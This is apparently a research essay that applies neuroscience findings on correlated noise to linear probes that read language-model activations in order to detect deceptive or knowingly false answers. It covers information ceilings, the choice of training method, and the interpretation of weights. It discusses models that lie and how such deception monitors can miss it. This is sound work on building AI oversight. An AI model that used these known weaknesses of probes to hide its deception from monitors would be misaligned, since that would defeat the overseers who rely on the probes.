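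Hu and colleagues prove that the best correlations always lie on the boundary of what is possible, but the sign rule may not lead there. In their example with three neurons, the direction of fastest initial gain pointed outside the quadrant that contained the best correlations. In another example, with 20 neurons, the best correlations followed the rule only while their overall strength was kept small, and departed from it increasingly as the researchers relaxed that limit.

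Information that depends on nearly perfect cancellation is also fragile. Hu and colleagues show that a small percentage change in the covariance matrix can change linear Fisher information by up to 2λmax/λmin times that percentage, where λmax and λmin are the variances along the cloud's widest and narrowest directions. For two features of equal variance, this factor is 6 at a correlation of 0.5 and 78 at 0.95. The noise correlations of a language model's features depend on the dataset, so a probe's very high d′ could depend on the particular answers that a researcher collected.

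Measuring a few pairs may not reveal the overall effect, because the effect of one correlation can depend on all the others. Neuroscientists therefore often shuffle the data. For a language model, a researcher would shuffle each feature's values separately among answers with the same label. This keeps each feature's shift and variance but removes the noise correlations. Refitting the probe on the shuffled data and comparing its d′ with the original probe's gives the total effect of the correlations.

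Whether correlation hurts or helps a probe depends on the chosen set of features. This matters less for neurons, which are separate cells. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns two features with unit variance and a correlation of 0.5 into two uncorrelated features with variances of 1.5 and 0.5. The best probe's d′ stays the same, but the shuffled baseline changes. A researcher who shuffles an autoencoder's latents and one who shuffles the raw numbers in the activation may therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

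### Why strong correlations can help where weak ones hurt

Nearby neurons often respond to similar stimuli and have strong positive noise correlations. The sign rule predicts that these correlations harm coding, yet many studies found that noise correlations improved it. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues, 2024) attributes this discrepancy to the strength of the correlations.

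Part of the explanation is visible in the formula for two features with a variance of 1:

d′² = (δ₁² + δ₂² − 2ρδ₁δ₂) / (1 − ρ²)

If both features shift up, a positive correlation lowers both the top and the bottom of this fraction. The top falls in proportion to ρ and the bottom in proportion to ρ², so a weak correlation always hurts. A strong one helps once ρ exceeds 2δ₁δ₂/(δ₁² + δ₂²), a threshold that both Mahuas and colleagues and Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke derive. With equal shifts the threshold is 1, which no correlation can exceed. With shifts of 1 and 0.5 it is 0.8:

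| ρ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′² | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.84 | 3.08 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the best probe gives the second feature a weight of zero because its shift of 0.5 is exactly what we would predict from the first feature's shift of 1. At higher correlations, the second feature rises less than we would predict from the first, so its best weight is negative even though it is higher in false answers. The probe then uses it mainly to cancel noise, much as it uses geography to reduce noise in the feature for city names.

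Mahuas and colleagues tested the idea on recordings from a rat's retina. They showed the retina three films, many times each, and measured the mutual information between the film and the spikes of pairs of neighbouring cells, then measured it again after shuffling the responses across repeats. The noise correlations between neighbours were positive in all three films. For a flickering checkerboard, where signal correlations were also positive, noise correlations generally reduced the information. For drifting stripes, they reduced or increased it depending on the sign of the signal correlation, as the sign rule predicts. For moving disks, signal correlations were positive and similar in size to the noise correlations, and the noise correlations increased the information.

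For small correlations, the gain in mutual information is approximately

ΔI ≈ (α/2) ρₙ (ρₙ − βρₛ)

where ρₙ is the noise correlation, ρₛ is the signal correlation, and α and β are at most 1. A positive noise correlation therefore helps once it exceeds βρₛ. The factor β shrinks when the neurons are more reliable, and also when one is more reliable than the other.

This is because a positive noise correlation adds noise to the sum of two responses and removes noise from their difference. If a stimulus can take many values, the sum may identify some of them and the difference others. A yes/no probe has less to gain because, with only two labels, two features that both shift have a signal correlation of exactly 1 or −1. If both shift up by the same amount, their difference contains no information about the label, so reducing its noise doesn't help. With a signal correlation of 1, the formula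 that Mahuas and colleagues give for Gaussian responses gives the same threshold as above, so strong positive noise correlation helps such a probe only if the features shift by unequal amounts relative to their noise.

If each feature keeps its variance, a higher correlation narrows the ellipse and shrinks its area, so there is less noise overall. This arguably biases the comparison in favour of strong correlations. Mahuas and colleagues repeated their calculation with the total noise, measured by its entropy, held constant. Strong correlations still helped, but they had to be stronger than before. The same adjustment to the example with shifts of 1 and 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.98, so much of the gain in that table comes from the smaller ellipse.

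The tradeoff between sums and differences also affects which details a decoder can recover. Mahuas and colleagues used recordings from a mouse to model 49 retinal cells, then trained linear decoders to reconstruct checkerboards with squares of different sizes. Noise correlations nearly doubled the information about small and medium squares and reduced it by less than 10% for the largest ones. By analogy, if deception raises a whole group of correlated features together, their noise correlations will tend to make it harder to detect, but could make differences within the group easier to read.

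### Where mutual information and Fisher information disagree

Mahuas and colleagues also simulated correlations that should be as harmful as possible. Two neurons encoded an angle, and at every angle the noise was largest along the direction in which their average responses moved as the angle changed. Linear Fisher information was always lower than for shuffled responses with the same individual variances. Mutual information was also lower when the correlations were weak, but strong correlations increased it unless the neurons' average responses were perfectly correlated.

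Fisher information measures how well nearly identical angles can be told apart, and it approximates the path of average responses as straight. Mutual information depends on all the angles at once, so the curve of that path matters. A long, thin ellipse that follows the curve at one point sticks out where the curve bends away, so it can overlap less with the ellipses at other angles than a rounder one would.

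For a yes/no label with equally many examples in each class, if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, mutual information depends only on d′, so the two measures rank probes in the same order. They can disagree when the covariances differ. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke describe two classes with identical averages and different noise correlations. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.8 in honest answers and −0.8 in deceptive ones, with the same averages and variances in both. Because the averages are the same, d′ is zero, and the best linear probe is no better than guessing. But a rule that checks whether both features are on the same side of their averages is right 80% of the time.

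Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke split mutual information into three parts to separate these effects. The first is the information that independent neurons would carry, the second comes from noise correlations that change with the stimulus, and the third comes from the interaction between signal and noise correlations. The sign rule applies only to the third part, which is also the only one that can be negative. A linear probe can't use the second part, so the activations may contain information about deception even when the probe fails to detect it.

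### Classes that are not Gaussian

Real activations are rarely Gaussian. *Understanding multivariate brain activity* points out that linear Fisher information doesn't require Gaussian noise. Similarly, w = Σ⁻¹Δμ still gives the highest d′ of any linear probe, because d′ depends only on averages and covariances. But when activations aren't Gaussian, d′ no longer determines the probe's accuracy, and a non-linear classifier may do better.

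In *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022) treat all the activations from one class, such as those for pictures of birds, as a solid shape called a manifold, without assuming that they follow a bell curve. It has a centre, which is the class's average activation, and axes along which the activations vary. The researchers give each manifold a random label of +1 or −1 and ask whether a flat boundary can put every point of every manifold on the correct side. The capacity is the largest number of manifolds per dimension for which this almost always works. It is 2 for single points in random positions and lower for manifolds with some width.

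The correlations in this calculation are between classes. Two centres are correlated if they lie in similar directions from the origin, and two sets of axes are correlated if the classes vary in similar ways. For spheres of radius r whose centres lie at a distance r₀ from the origin, the correlations enter the capacity only through two products:

effective distance = r₀√(1 − ψ)  and  effective radius = r√(1 − λ)

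where ψ is the correlation between centres and λ is the correlation between axes. Correlated centres therefore act as if the classes were closer together, and correlated axes act as if the classes were smaller. A value of 0.75 for ψ halves the effective distance, and a value of 0.75 for λ halves the effective radius. If the boundary needs no safety margin, only the ratio of the two products matters, so these two changes cancel out.

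The part that all the class centres share can't help to distinguish one class from another. Directions of variation that all the classes share don't make them harder to separate, because a single boundary can ignore those directions for every class at once. Wakhloo and colleagues find that when these axes are perfectly correlated, spheres are as easy to separate as points.

The exact results for spheres assume equal correlations between all classes, but Wakhloo and colleagues also tested the general formula on activations from ResNet50, an image-recognition network. It closely matched the capacity they found by simulation. An earlier method, which only approximated the correlations, greatly overestimated the capacity in the later layers.

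Applying this to a deception probe requires care, because the calculation uses random labels. Suppose each kind of lie, such as lies about facts or about completed work, forms its own manifold, and so does each kind of honest answer. Random labels often put two similar classes on opposite sides of the boundary, which is why similar centres lower the capacity. A deception probe has one fixed labelling, so if the centres for different lies resemble one another and differ from those for honest answers, the resemblance makes the two groups easier to separate. Shared axes should help under either kind of labelling. If lies and honest answers all vary with length and tone in the same way, one probe can be insensitive to length and tone across all of them.

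## Whether adding correlated features stops adding information

A probe on a language model can read thousands of features, far more than the two or three in the examples so far. If each one adds a little information about deception, a probe that reads enough of them should be close to perfect. Neuroscientists once hoped the same of neurons, but since 1994 they have argued over whether correlated noise limits the total information a group of neurons can carry. An analysis published in September 2026 contradicts several earlier findings of such a limit.

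### A ceiling on the pool

A single sensory neuron can often detect a subtle change in a stimulus about as well as a trained observer can, even though an animal has many such neurons and averaging over them should cancel much of their noise. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) offered an explanation in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*. They recorded pairs of neurons while showing the same stimulus repeatedly, and found an average noise correlation of only 0.12. They calculated that even this weak correlation can severely limit what a pool of neurons signals.

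Suppose that N features each have a variance of 1, that all of them go up by 1 when an answer is knowingly false, and that every pair has a noise correlation of ρ. The best probe adds them with equal weights. The sum shifts by N and has a variance of N + N(N − 1)ρ, so

d′² = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.1, a hundred features give a d′² of 9.2, compared with 100 if they were uncorrelated, and no number of features can give more than 1/ρ = 10. At the measured correlation of 0.12, the limit is 8.3, so even an unlimited pool of neurons would have a d′ only 2.9 times that of one neuron.

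Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, give a formula that explains why the later features add so little. A new feature raises d′² by

(δ − δ̂)² / ω

where δ is the feature's shift, δ̂ is the shift that the existing features would lead us to predict, and ω is the part of its variance that they can't predict. The gain is never negative, and it is zero when the shift is exactly as predicted. In the example above, the first hundred features predict a shift of 0.92 for the next one. Its actual shift is 1, so it adds only 0.0075 to d′², whereas the first feature added 1.

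### Features that shift by different amounts

Correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 in a motion-sensitive area of the monkey brain led Shadlen and Newsome to suggest that accuracy stops improving beyond about 100 neurons. Abbott and Dayan (1999), in *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, objected that the brain need not read its neurons by averaging them. If half of the features go up by 1 and the other half go down by 1, the best probe subtracts one half from the other. Noise that all the features share then cancels, and

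d′² = N / (1 − ρ)

With a hundred features and ρ = 0.1, this is 111, slightly more than independent features would give.

Abbott and Dayan worked out the general case, in which the shifts can have any sizes. If the shifts have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s across features, their result comes to

d′² = Nm² / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) + Ns² / (1 − ρ)

The first term never exceeds m²/ρ, but the second grows in proportion to N, however small s is, because the probe can always compare features that shift more with features that shift less. The table shows d′² at ρ = 0.1.

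| Number of features | All shift by 1 | Shifts average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 | Half up by 1, half down by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 19 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 110 | 1,111 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 1,010 | 11,111 |

Abbott and Dayan concluded that correlation does not generally stop information from growing as neurons are added, because real neurons differ in what they respond to. They also tested correlations that weaken as neurons' preferences become less alike. In large populations, information still grew in proportion to the number of neurons, but more slowly than with independent neurons. When the correlation between neighbours was 0.5, it grew a third as fast.

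The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated, which lets the probe subtract the shared noise cleanly. But neurons with similar preferences tend to share more noise than neurons with different ones. Suppose half of N features go up by 1 and half go down by 1, with a correlation of ρ₁ inside each half and ρ₂ between the halves. Then

d′² = N / (1 + (N/2 − 1)ρ₁ − (N/2)ρ₂)

If the correlation within each half is ρ₁ = 0.1 and the correlation between the halves is ρ₂ = 0.05, a hundred features give as much information as 29 independent ones, and adding more features can't raise that number above 2/(ρ₁ − ρ₂) = 40. If ρ₂ is larger than ρ₁, the features can give much more information than independent features would. With ρ₁ = 0.01 and ρ₂ = 0.025, a hundred features give as much as 417 independent ones.

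Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2014), in *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons*, studied this arrangement with simulated neurons that either fire or stay silent. Correlations of about 0.01 to 0.03 reduced the error rate by many orders of magnitude in populations of fewer than a hundred neurons. Stronger correlation between the two pools lowered the error rate, while stronger correlation within a pool raised it. The individual correlations in the two examples above also look unremarkable, but an excess of 0.05 within the halves cuts the d′² of a hundred features to 29, and an excess of 0.015 between them raises it to 417. So we can't tell whether a pool has a ceiling from an average correlation, such as the 0.12 that Zohary and colleagues measured.

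### Noise that looks exactly like the signal

Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, identified the pattern of noise that does create a ceiling. It moves all the features together along the mean difference Δμ, each in proportion to its own shift. Let Σ₀ be the covariance without this noise and let I₀ be the corresponding d′². The new covariance is

Σ = Σ₀ + εΔμΔμᵀ

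where ε measures the strength of the added noise. The effect on a probe takes only a few steps to derive. Multiplying all of a probe's weights by the same number doesn't change its d′, so we can choose that number to make the two classes' average scores differ by exactly 1. The variance of the score is then

wᵀΣ₀w + ε(w·Δμ)² = wᵀΣ₀w + ε

The added noise contributes ε to every probe, whatever its weights, and so the best weights are the same as before. Without the added noise, the smallest possible variance is 1/I₀. With it, the smallest is 1/I₀ + ε, and inverting this gives

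I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

If I₀ keeps growing as we add features, I approaches 1/ε but never exceeds it. The pool that Zohary and colleagues worried about is a special case where ε equals ρ, because its features all shift alike and share their noise equally.

Noise of this kind can be hard to detect by measuring correlations between pairs of features. Suppose each feature has a variance of about 1 and shifts by 0.3, and ε is 0.1. Then d′² cannot exceed 10 however many of these features are added, yet the limiting noise adds only 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.009 to the correlation between any two of them. Other correlations, perhaps ten times as large, may not reduce the information at all. Moreno-Bote and colleagues conclude that the limiting noise is easier to detect by its effect on a decoder.

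Such noise arises when an early stage makes an error and later stages copy it. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, point out that neurons in the cortex receive their input from a smaller population and must inherit its noise. Suppose the input cells respond to stripes tilted at 45 degrees as they normally would to stripes at 46. Every neuron that relies on them then responds as if the stripes were at 46. Reading more of these neurons won't correct the error, because they all share it. Something similar could happen in a language model if an early layer represented a fact incorrectly and many later features depended on that representation.

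Mahuas and colleagues found that strong correlations of this type increased mutual information, but the gain depended on the average responses following a curved path. A yes/no label has only two average responses, and the path between them is a straight line. So if the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the ceiling on d′ also limits mutual information.

### Recordings of hundreds and thousands of neurons

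Kafashan and colleagues looked for a limit on information in the brain by recording 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice watching moving stripes. They estimated how much information random subsets of each population carried about the direction of movement. This information grew more slowly than the number of neurons, but it grew in proportion to that number after they removed the noise correlations by shuffling.

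They then fitted the measured growth with

I = 1 / (1/(cN) + 1/I∞)

where c is the information each neuron would add without limiting noise and I∞ is the ceiling. This is the formula of Moreno-Bote and colleagues, with cN for I₀ and 1/I∞ for ε. The fits implied that tens of thousands of neurons hold 95% of the information, in an area that has hundreds of thousands. That is a long extrapolation from fewer than 400.

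Hazon, Minces and colleagues (2022), in *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity*, found signs of a ceiling in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that encodes an animal's location. They recorded 151 to 497 neurons at a time while mice ran along a 120 cm track, and used linear classifiers to decode each mouse's position. The typical error levelled off at about 10 cm, roughly the length of a mouse. Fits of the same type of curve suggested that accuracy stops improving noticeably somewhere between about 350 and 1,400 neurons, depending on the animal. After shuffling, the error kept falling as the researchers added neurons.

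Moosavi and colleagues argue that a good fit to such a curve can't establish a ceiling. The formula allows I₀ to be any quantity that grows without limit, and nobody knows ε in advance. For example, suppose information grows as the square root of N, which has no ceiling. A saturating curve that matches it at 100 and 400 neurons stays within about 6% of it in between. But the curve can never exceed 30, while the true value at 10,000 neurons is 100.

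Their own test uses a larger dataset, which other researchers had collected. It contains 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from the visual cortex of each of five mice, which watched stationary stripes tilted at between 43 and 47 degrees. Moosavi and colleagues divided the trials at 45 degrees to make two classes. They then split d′² into contributions from the principal components of the noise:

d′² = sum over components of |Δμ|² cos²θᵢ / λᵢ

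Here λᵢ is the variance of the noise along component i, and cos²θᵢ is the share of the squared mean difference that lies along it. In a random sample of N neurons, |Δμ|² and the variance of the largest noise components both grow in proportion to N, so each of these components contributes a fixed amount of information regardless of N. Whether the total has a ceiling depends on how quickly the contributions shrink from one component to the next.

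Two measured patterns determine this. The variance of component i fell with its rank as i^−(1+α), and the share of the mean difference along a component was proportional to its variance raised to a power γ. The contribution of component i is therefore proportional to

i^−(1+α)(γ−1)

A sum of such terms stays finite only if they shrink faster than 1/i, which requires (1 + α)(γ − 1) to be greater than 1. In one mouse, α was 0.164 and γ was 1.415, so the product was 0.483. With that α, information would have a ceiling only if γ exceeded 1.859. With the measured values, information grows without limit as N^0.517. The neurons are highly redundant, so ten times as many give only about 3.3 times the information.

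The other four mice showed the same result. After correcting for the limited number of trials, α averaged 0.10 and γ averaged 1.26, compared with a critical value of 1.91 for γ. γ was below the critical value in every animal. Moosavi and colleagues also applied one of the earlier methods, which keeps only a few dimensions of the activity, to simulated data in which information had no ceiling. The method still produced a ceiling because it discarded the many small noise components that carried information.

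This is the strongest evidence so far on the visual cortex, although it too relies on extrapolation. It assumes that the two patterns continue beyond the recorded neurons, and the estimates of γ come from subsets of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons. The mice were also passively viewing a narrow range of angles. Information about a picture can't exceed what the eye supplied, so it must stop growing at some point, but Moosavi and colleagues found that noise correlations in the visual cortex do not stop it. They did not analyse the hippocampus, where Hazon and colleagues saw the error level off within the range they recorded.

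This result does not contradict the theory of limiting noise. Moosavi and colleagues prove that if information levels off as one samples more neurons from a fixed population, the covariance must contain a term of the form εΔμΔμᵀ. Moreno-Bote and colleagues had shown this only for particular kinds of covariance.

### Correlation that hurt decoding and correlation that helped

Correlation often has only a modest effect in smaller populations of neurons. In *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions*, Chaplin, Hagan and colleagues (2018) recorded 17 groups of 4 to 27 units (single neurons or small clusters) in anaesthetised marmosets shown dots drifting left or right. They measured how many of the dots had to move together for a linear decoder to be right 82% of the time. Removing the noise correlations lowered this threshold by a median of 2.7%, so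 correlation had made decoding slightly worse.

The average correlation was 0.23. If the units in a typical group of 11 had all shifted the same way, this correlation would have cut d′² to less than a third of its value for independent units. The actual loss was probably small because most groups mixed units preferring leftward motion with units preferring rightward motion.

Correlation seems to have helped a classifier distinguish brain scans in *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification* (Bejjanki, Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues, 2017). Seventeen people looked at faces, scenes or a blank screen in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The researchers calculated each voxel's average noise correlation with the voxels that preferred the opposite category, using scans of the participants at rest. A classifier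 trained on the 1% of voxels with the highest correlations was more accurate than one trained on the 1% with the lowest, and accuracy rose steadily with correlation between those extremes.

The sign rule predicts this for features that shift in opposite directions. But the comparison is between different voxels, not the same voxels with and without their correlations. Voxels with a strong preference for one category also tended to have higher correlations, which could explain part of the advantage. Bejjanki and colleagues used simulations to argue that preference and correlation have separate effects.

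### Information that the rest of the brain may not use

All these results are for the best linear decoder, whose weights are adjusted for the correlations. The brain may read its neurons in some other way. Chaplin and colleagues found that a decoder trained on shuffled data, and so unable to account for correlations, had a median threshold 1.6% higher on real data than one trained on real data.

Correlated noise can do more harm when a decoder has to handle many stimuli with one set of weights. When a monkey pays attention to something, its perception improves and the average noise correlation in its visual cortex falls. It isn't obvious why the lower correlation should matter, since the best decoder for a particular task can ignore most shared noise. In *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability*, Ni, Huang and colleagues studied two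 monkeys that had to report when a striped patch changed its tilt. The tilt could change by any of five amounts, and the monkeys couldn't predict which.

The researchers fitted one linear decoder to detect the middle-sized change as well as possible, and another to predict whether the monkey would report it. Attention barely affected the first decoder but strongly improved the second. The second also performed worse when the average correlation was high (r = −0.38 in one monkey and −0.30 in the other), while the first showed no significant relationship. In a simulated brain circuit, a decoder built to handle every angle with the same weights responded to attention much as the second decoder did. Ni and colleagues propose that the monkeys also use a general strategy, which makes them vulnerable to noise that a specialised decoder would cancel. A single deception probe meant to catch every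 kind of lie has a task similar to the general decoder's.

Correlation can also make a readout more effective while reducing the information available to it. In mice performing two perceptual tasks, noise correlations in the posterior parietal cortex lowered the information about the stimulus, yet they were higher when the mice chose correctly. The animals' choices depended partly on whether neurons' signals agreed, and the signals of correlated neurons agree more often.

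For example, suppose two neurons each give the right answer 80% of the time, and the animal acts only when they agree. If the neurons are independent, they are both right on 64% of trials, both wrong on 4%, and disagree on 32%. If they are correlated, they might be both right on 75%, both wrong on 15%, and disagree on 10%. The correlated pair gives less information about a yes/no stimulus, 0.31 bits instead of 0.46, but the animal makes the right choice on 75% of trials instead of 64%. It also makes more wrong choices, so the correlation helps only if failing to act is harmful.

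Information must also survive the noise added at the next stage. *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits* (2016) argues that we should judge correlations by this as well as by the information they leave in the first stage. Noise along the mean difference limits information, but the information that remains is robust to added noise. For example, two populations of a hundred features might each have a squared mean difference of 100 and a d′² of 10. In the first, the mean difference lies entirely along a direction in which the noise has a variance of 10. In the second, only 1% of the squared mean difference is useful, and it lies along a direction with a noise variance of 0.1. The rest lies along directions so noisy that it adds almost nothing to d′². If the next stage adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to every feature, d′² falls to 9.1 in the first population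 and to 0.9 in the second.

A probe shows what can be read from a language model's activation, but it doesn't show what the model's later layers read. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a model that stores two copies of a sentence's grammatical structure. A probe may learn to use one copy while the later layers use the other. If a researcher then changes only the copy the probe uses, the model's output stays the same, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use grammatical structure.

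### Running the test on a language model

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on a language model. The nearest result is in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), which ranked the neurons of several older models by their usefulness to a probe. In two of them, BERT and XLNet, a probe using about 400 neurons (4% of the total) labeled words' parts of speech and meanings about as accurately as one using all the neurons.

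This shows considerable redundancy, but accuracy is the wrong measure for detecting a ceiling on information, because it levels off near 100% even when information keeps growing. Suppose each feature is independent and adds 0.1 to d′². Going from 100 features to 400 raises d′² from 10 to 40, but accuracy only from 94.3% to 99.9%. AUROC has the same problem. Picking the most useful neurons first also makes the curve flatten sooner than it would for random subsets.

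A proper test would start with many answers that carry the same two labels. The researcher would draw random subsets of neurons of increasing size, estimate d′² for each with a correction for limited data, and repeat this with shuffled data. If the curve for the original data bends and the shuffled one doesn't, noise correlations are the cause. To find out whether the bend leads to a ceiling, the researcher would measure how the variance of each noise component grows with subset size, and how much of the mean difference lies along that component. Keeping only the largest components, or only an autoencoder's most active latents, could create a false ceiling like the one Moosavi and colleagues produced in simulation.

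The test is easier in one respect in a language model than in a brain, because a researcher can record every neuron in a layer. They would need to extrapolate only to larger models, and could compare models of different sizes directly. The difficulty is getting enough labelled answers. The mouse dataset had roughly 1,900 to 2,700 trials per class, and even that was too few to measure the noise of all the neurons without corrections. Zhang and colleagues' deception test had 37 falsified reports.

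Wrong labels would also produce a ceiling of their own. If a fraction p of the answers in each class has the wrong label, those answers sit a full mean difference away from the rest of their class, which adds variance exactly along Δμ. Working this through gives

ε = p(1 − p) / (1 − 2p)²

With 5% of the labels wrong, d′² can't exceed 17, no matter how many features the probe reads or how clearly the model represents deception. With 10% wrong, the limit is 7. A plateau in a deception probe's d′² could therefore come from wrong labels instead of the model. A task like Jayabahu's game would be the safest place to start, because the researcher sets the secret bit and knows the correct label for every answer.

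## Which direction a probe learns when features are redundant

The calculations so far have mostly used the best linear probe, whose weights are w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. In practice, researchers fit a probe to a limited number of labelled answers, and the common training methods treat correlated features differently. Two probes can perform almost equally well even when one gives a feature a positive weight and the other gives it a negative weight.

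### Four training methods and what they do with copies

The simplest method, the difference of means, uses the measured Δμ as the weights. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also measures Σ and uses Σ⁻¹Δμ. Logistic regression turns each score into a probability that the answer is knowingly false and chooses the weights that make the actual labels most probable, without measuring Δμ or Σ. Researchers usually add a penalty that keeps the weights small. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values.

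Logistic regression accounts for covariance without estimating it explicitly. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, its direction approaches the LDA direction as the data grow, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. A very strong L2 penalty moves the direction towards the difference of means.

Suppose a feature appears twice in the activations, with identical values. Only the sum of the two weights affects the probe's score. If that sum is 1, the L2 penalty is 1 when all the weight is on one copy, but ½² + ½² = ½ when the copies share it equally, so L2 spreads the weight evenly. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases, so the result depends on the fitting algorithm or, if the copies differ slightly, on which one fits the training answers better. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) illustrates this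 with two voxels that carry the same signal, where an L1-penalised decoder may pick one arbitrarily.

The difference of means gives every copy its full weight, so it counts the same evidence repeatedly. Take nine exact copies of one feature and a single independent feature, each with a variance of 1 and a shift of 1. The best probe has a d′² of 2. The difference of means adds all ten, which gives a shift of 10, a variance of 81 + 1 = 82, and a d′² of only 1.22, because the copied feature gets nine times the weight of the independent one.

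| Method | Two exact copies | A feature that shares noise but doesn't shift | Uses covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Full weight on each | Zero weight | No |
| LDA | No unique answer; an even split with slight regularisation | Weight that cancels the noise | Yes |
| Logistic regression, L2 | Even split | Cancelling weight, smaller under a strong penalty | Indirectly |
| Logistic regression, L1 | Any split, often all on one | Cancelling weight, zero under a strong penalty | Indirectly |

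The difference of means and LDA agree only if Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ, according to a lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). Geometrically, the line between the two clouds' centres must run along one of the clouds' principal axes. Two features with equal variances and equal shifts meet this condition whatever their correlation, but the ten features above don't.

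### A large weight on a feature that carries no signal

Suppose one feature tracks falsehood and another tracks the length of the answer. Knowingly false answers are no longer or shorter on average than the others, so Δμ = (1, 0). Both features have a variance of 1. Long answers also raise the falsehood feature, which gives the two a noise correlation of 0.8. The best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ = (2.78, −2.22)

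and d′ is 1.67, an AUROC of 0.88. The difference of means ignores length and has a d′ of 1, an AUROC of 0.76.

The probe subtracts length only to cancel noise, as the earlier probe did with geography, so its weights don't show that lies tend to be short. Among answers with the same label, the best probe's score is uncorrelated with length, while the difference-of-means score has a correlation of 0.8 with it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar contrast in Llama-3.1-8B. It plotted each probe's score against the main direction of variation that remained in the activations. The difference-of-means score was partly aligned with that direction, but the scores from a covariance-corrected probe and logistic regression were not.

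*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2013) warned brain researchers about this mistake. In its example, two measurement channels had a negative noise correlation, and only one of them differed between the conditions. The best classifier gave the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Haufe et al. point out that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

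Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix. In the example with length, this gives

- falsehood: 1 × 2.78 + 0.8 × (−2.22) = 1
- length: 0.8 × 2.78 + 1 × (−2.22) = 0

The result, Σw, gives each feature's covariance with the probe's score. Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, because it extracts a signal, and Σw a pattern, because it describes where the signal appears. They use the covariance over all the data rather than within each class, but for this probe this difference only multiplies the pattern by a constant.

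They tested the remedy on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor that partly overlapped with it made up 60%, and the rest was noise. The weights from unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76, while all the patterns computed from the weights reached 0.96 or more. Every set of weights, including the sparse L1 weights, was large in a corner of the channel grid where there was no signal. Those weights were also stable across datasets, so they would have passed a significance test. An L1 probe's short list of features therefore doesn't reliably show which features encode deception.

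The pattern has limits too. For LDA, Σw is just Δμ, which a researcher can calculate without training a probe. The pattern also includes any feature that happens to differ between the classes. If most of the lies in a dataset are secrets, it will include secrecy. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest interpreting only a decoder's performance, not its weights.

The difference between filters and patterns also matters when researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. Adding the probe direction from the example would push the length feature down by 2.22 for every 2.78 it adds to falsehood, although lies are no shorter than other answers. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions,

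w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes a strong correction for covariance, and a large one gives the difference of means. They used truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. In all six combinations of model and concept, steering worked best closer to the difference of means than probing did. The same held for 59 of the 60 combinations they tested when they also varied the layer.

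### When a group does worse than one of its members

The harm from ignoring correlation can outweigh the benefit of extra features. In *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes*, Ruda, Zylberberg and Field (2020) recorded from rat retinas at daylight and moonlight levels. They used the activity of small groups of neighbouring cells to decode the brightness of one square in a flickering checkerboard. One decoder modelled the correlations in the cells' noise, and another treated the noise as independent between cells.

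Modelling the correlations gave 22% more information in daylight and 105% more in moonlight, where the correlations were stronger. Ruda and colleagues also decoded the same square from the group's central cell alone. In moonlight, this outperformed the independent decoder for the whole group 83% of the time on average, and in the groups where it did better, it gave 75% more information. They call this population failure. When neighbouring cells fire together because of shared noise, a decoder that assumes independence counts each cell's firing as separate evidence.

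This happened with a cell type that had strong noise correlations. For another type, which had weaker correlations, modelling them added only 3% in daylight and 4% in moonlight.

Two features are enough to reproduce the failure, such as the earlier pair with variances of 1 and shifts of 1 and 0.5. A probe that assumes independence gives them weights of 1 and 0.5, so

d′² = 1.25² / (1.25 + ρ)

With no correlation, this is 1.25. It falls below 1, the value for the stronger feature alone, once ρ exceeds about 0.31. At ρ = 0.8 it is 0.76, while a probe with the right weights still reaches 1.25.

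Language models show a large cost too. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, had three small models answer trivia questions, then appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer. The probes had to read whether the appended word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither an answer's length nor the word itself could reveal the label. On validation questions, each method's best layer gave these AUROCs:

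| Model | Difference of means | Logistic regression, L2 | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
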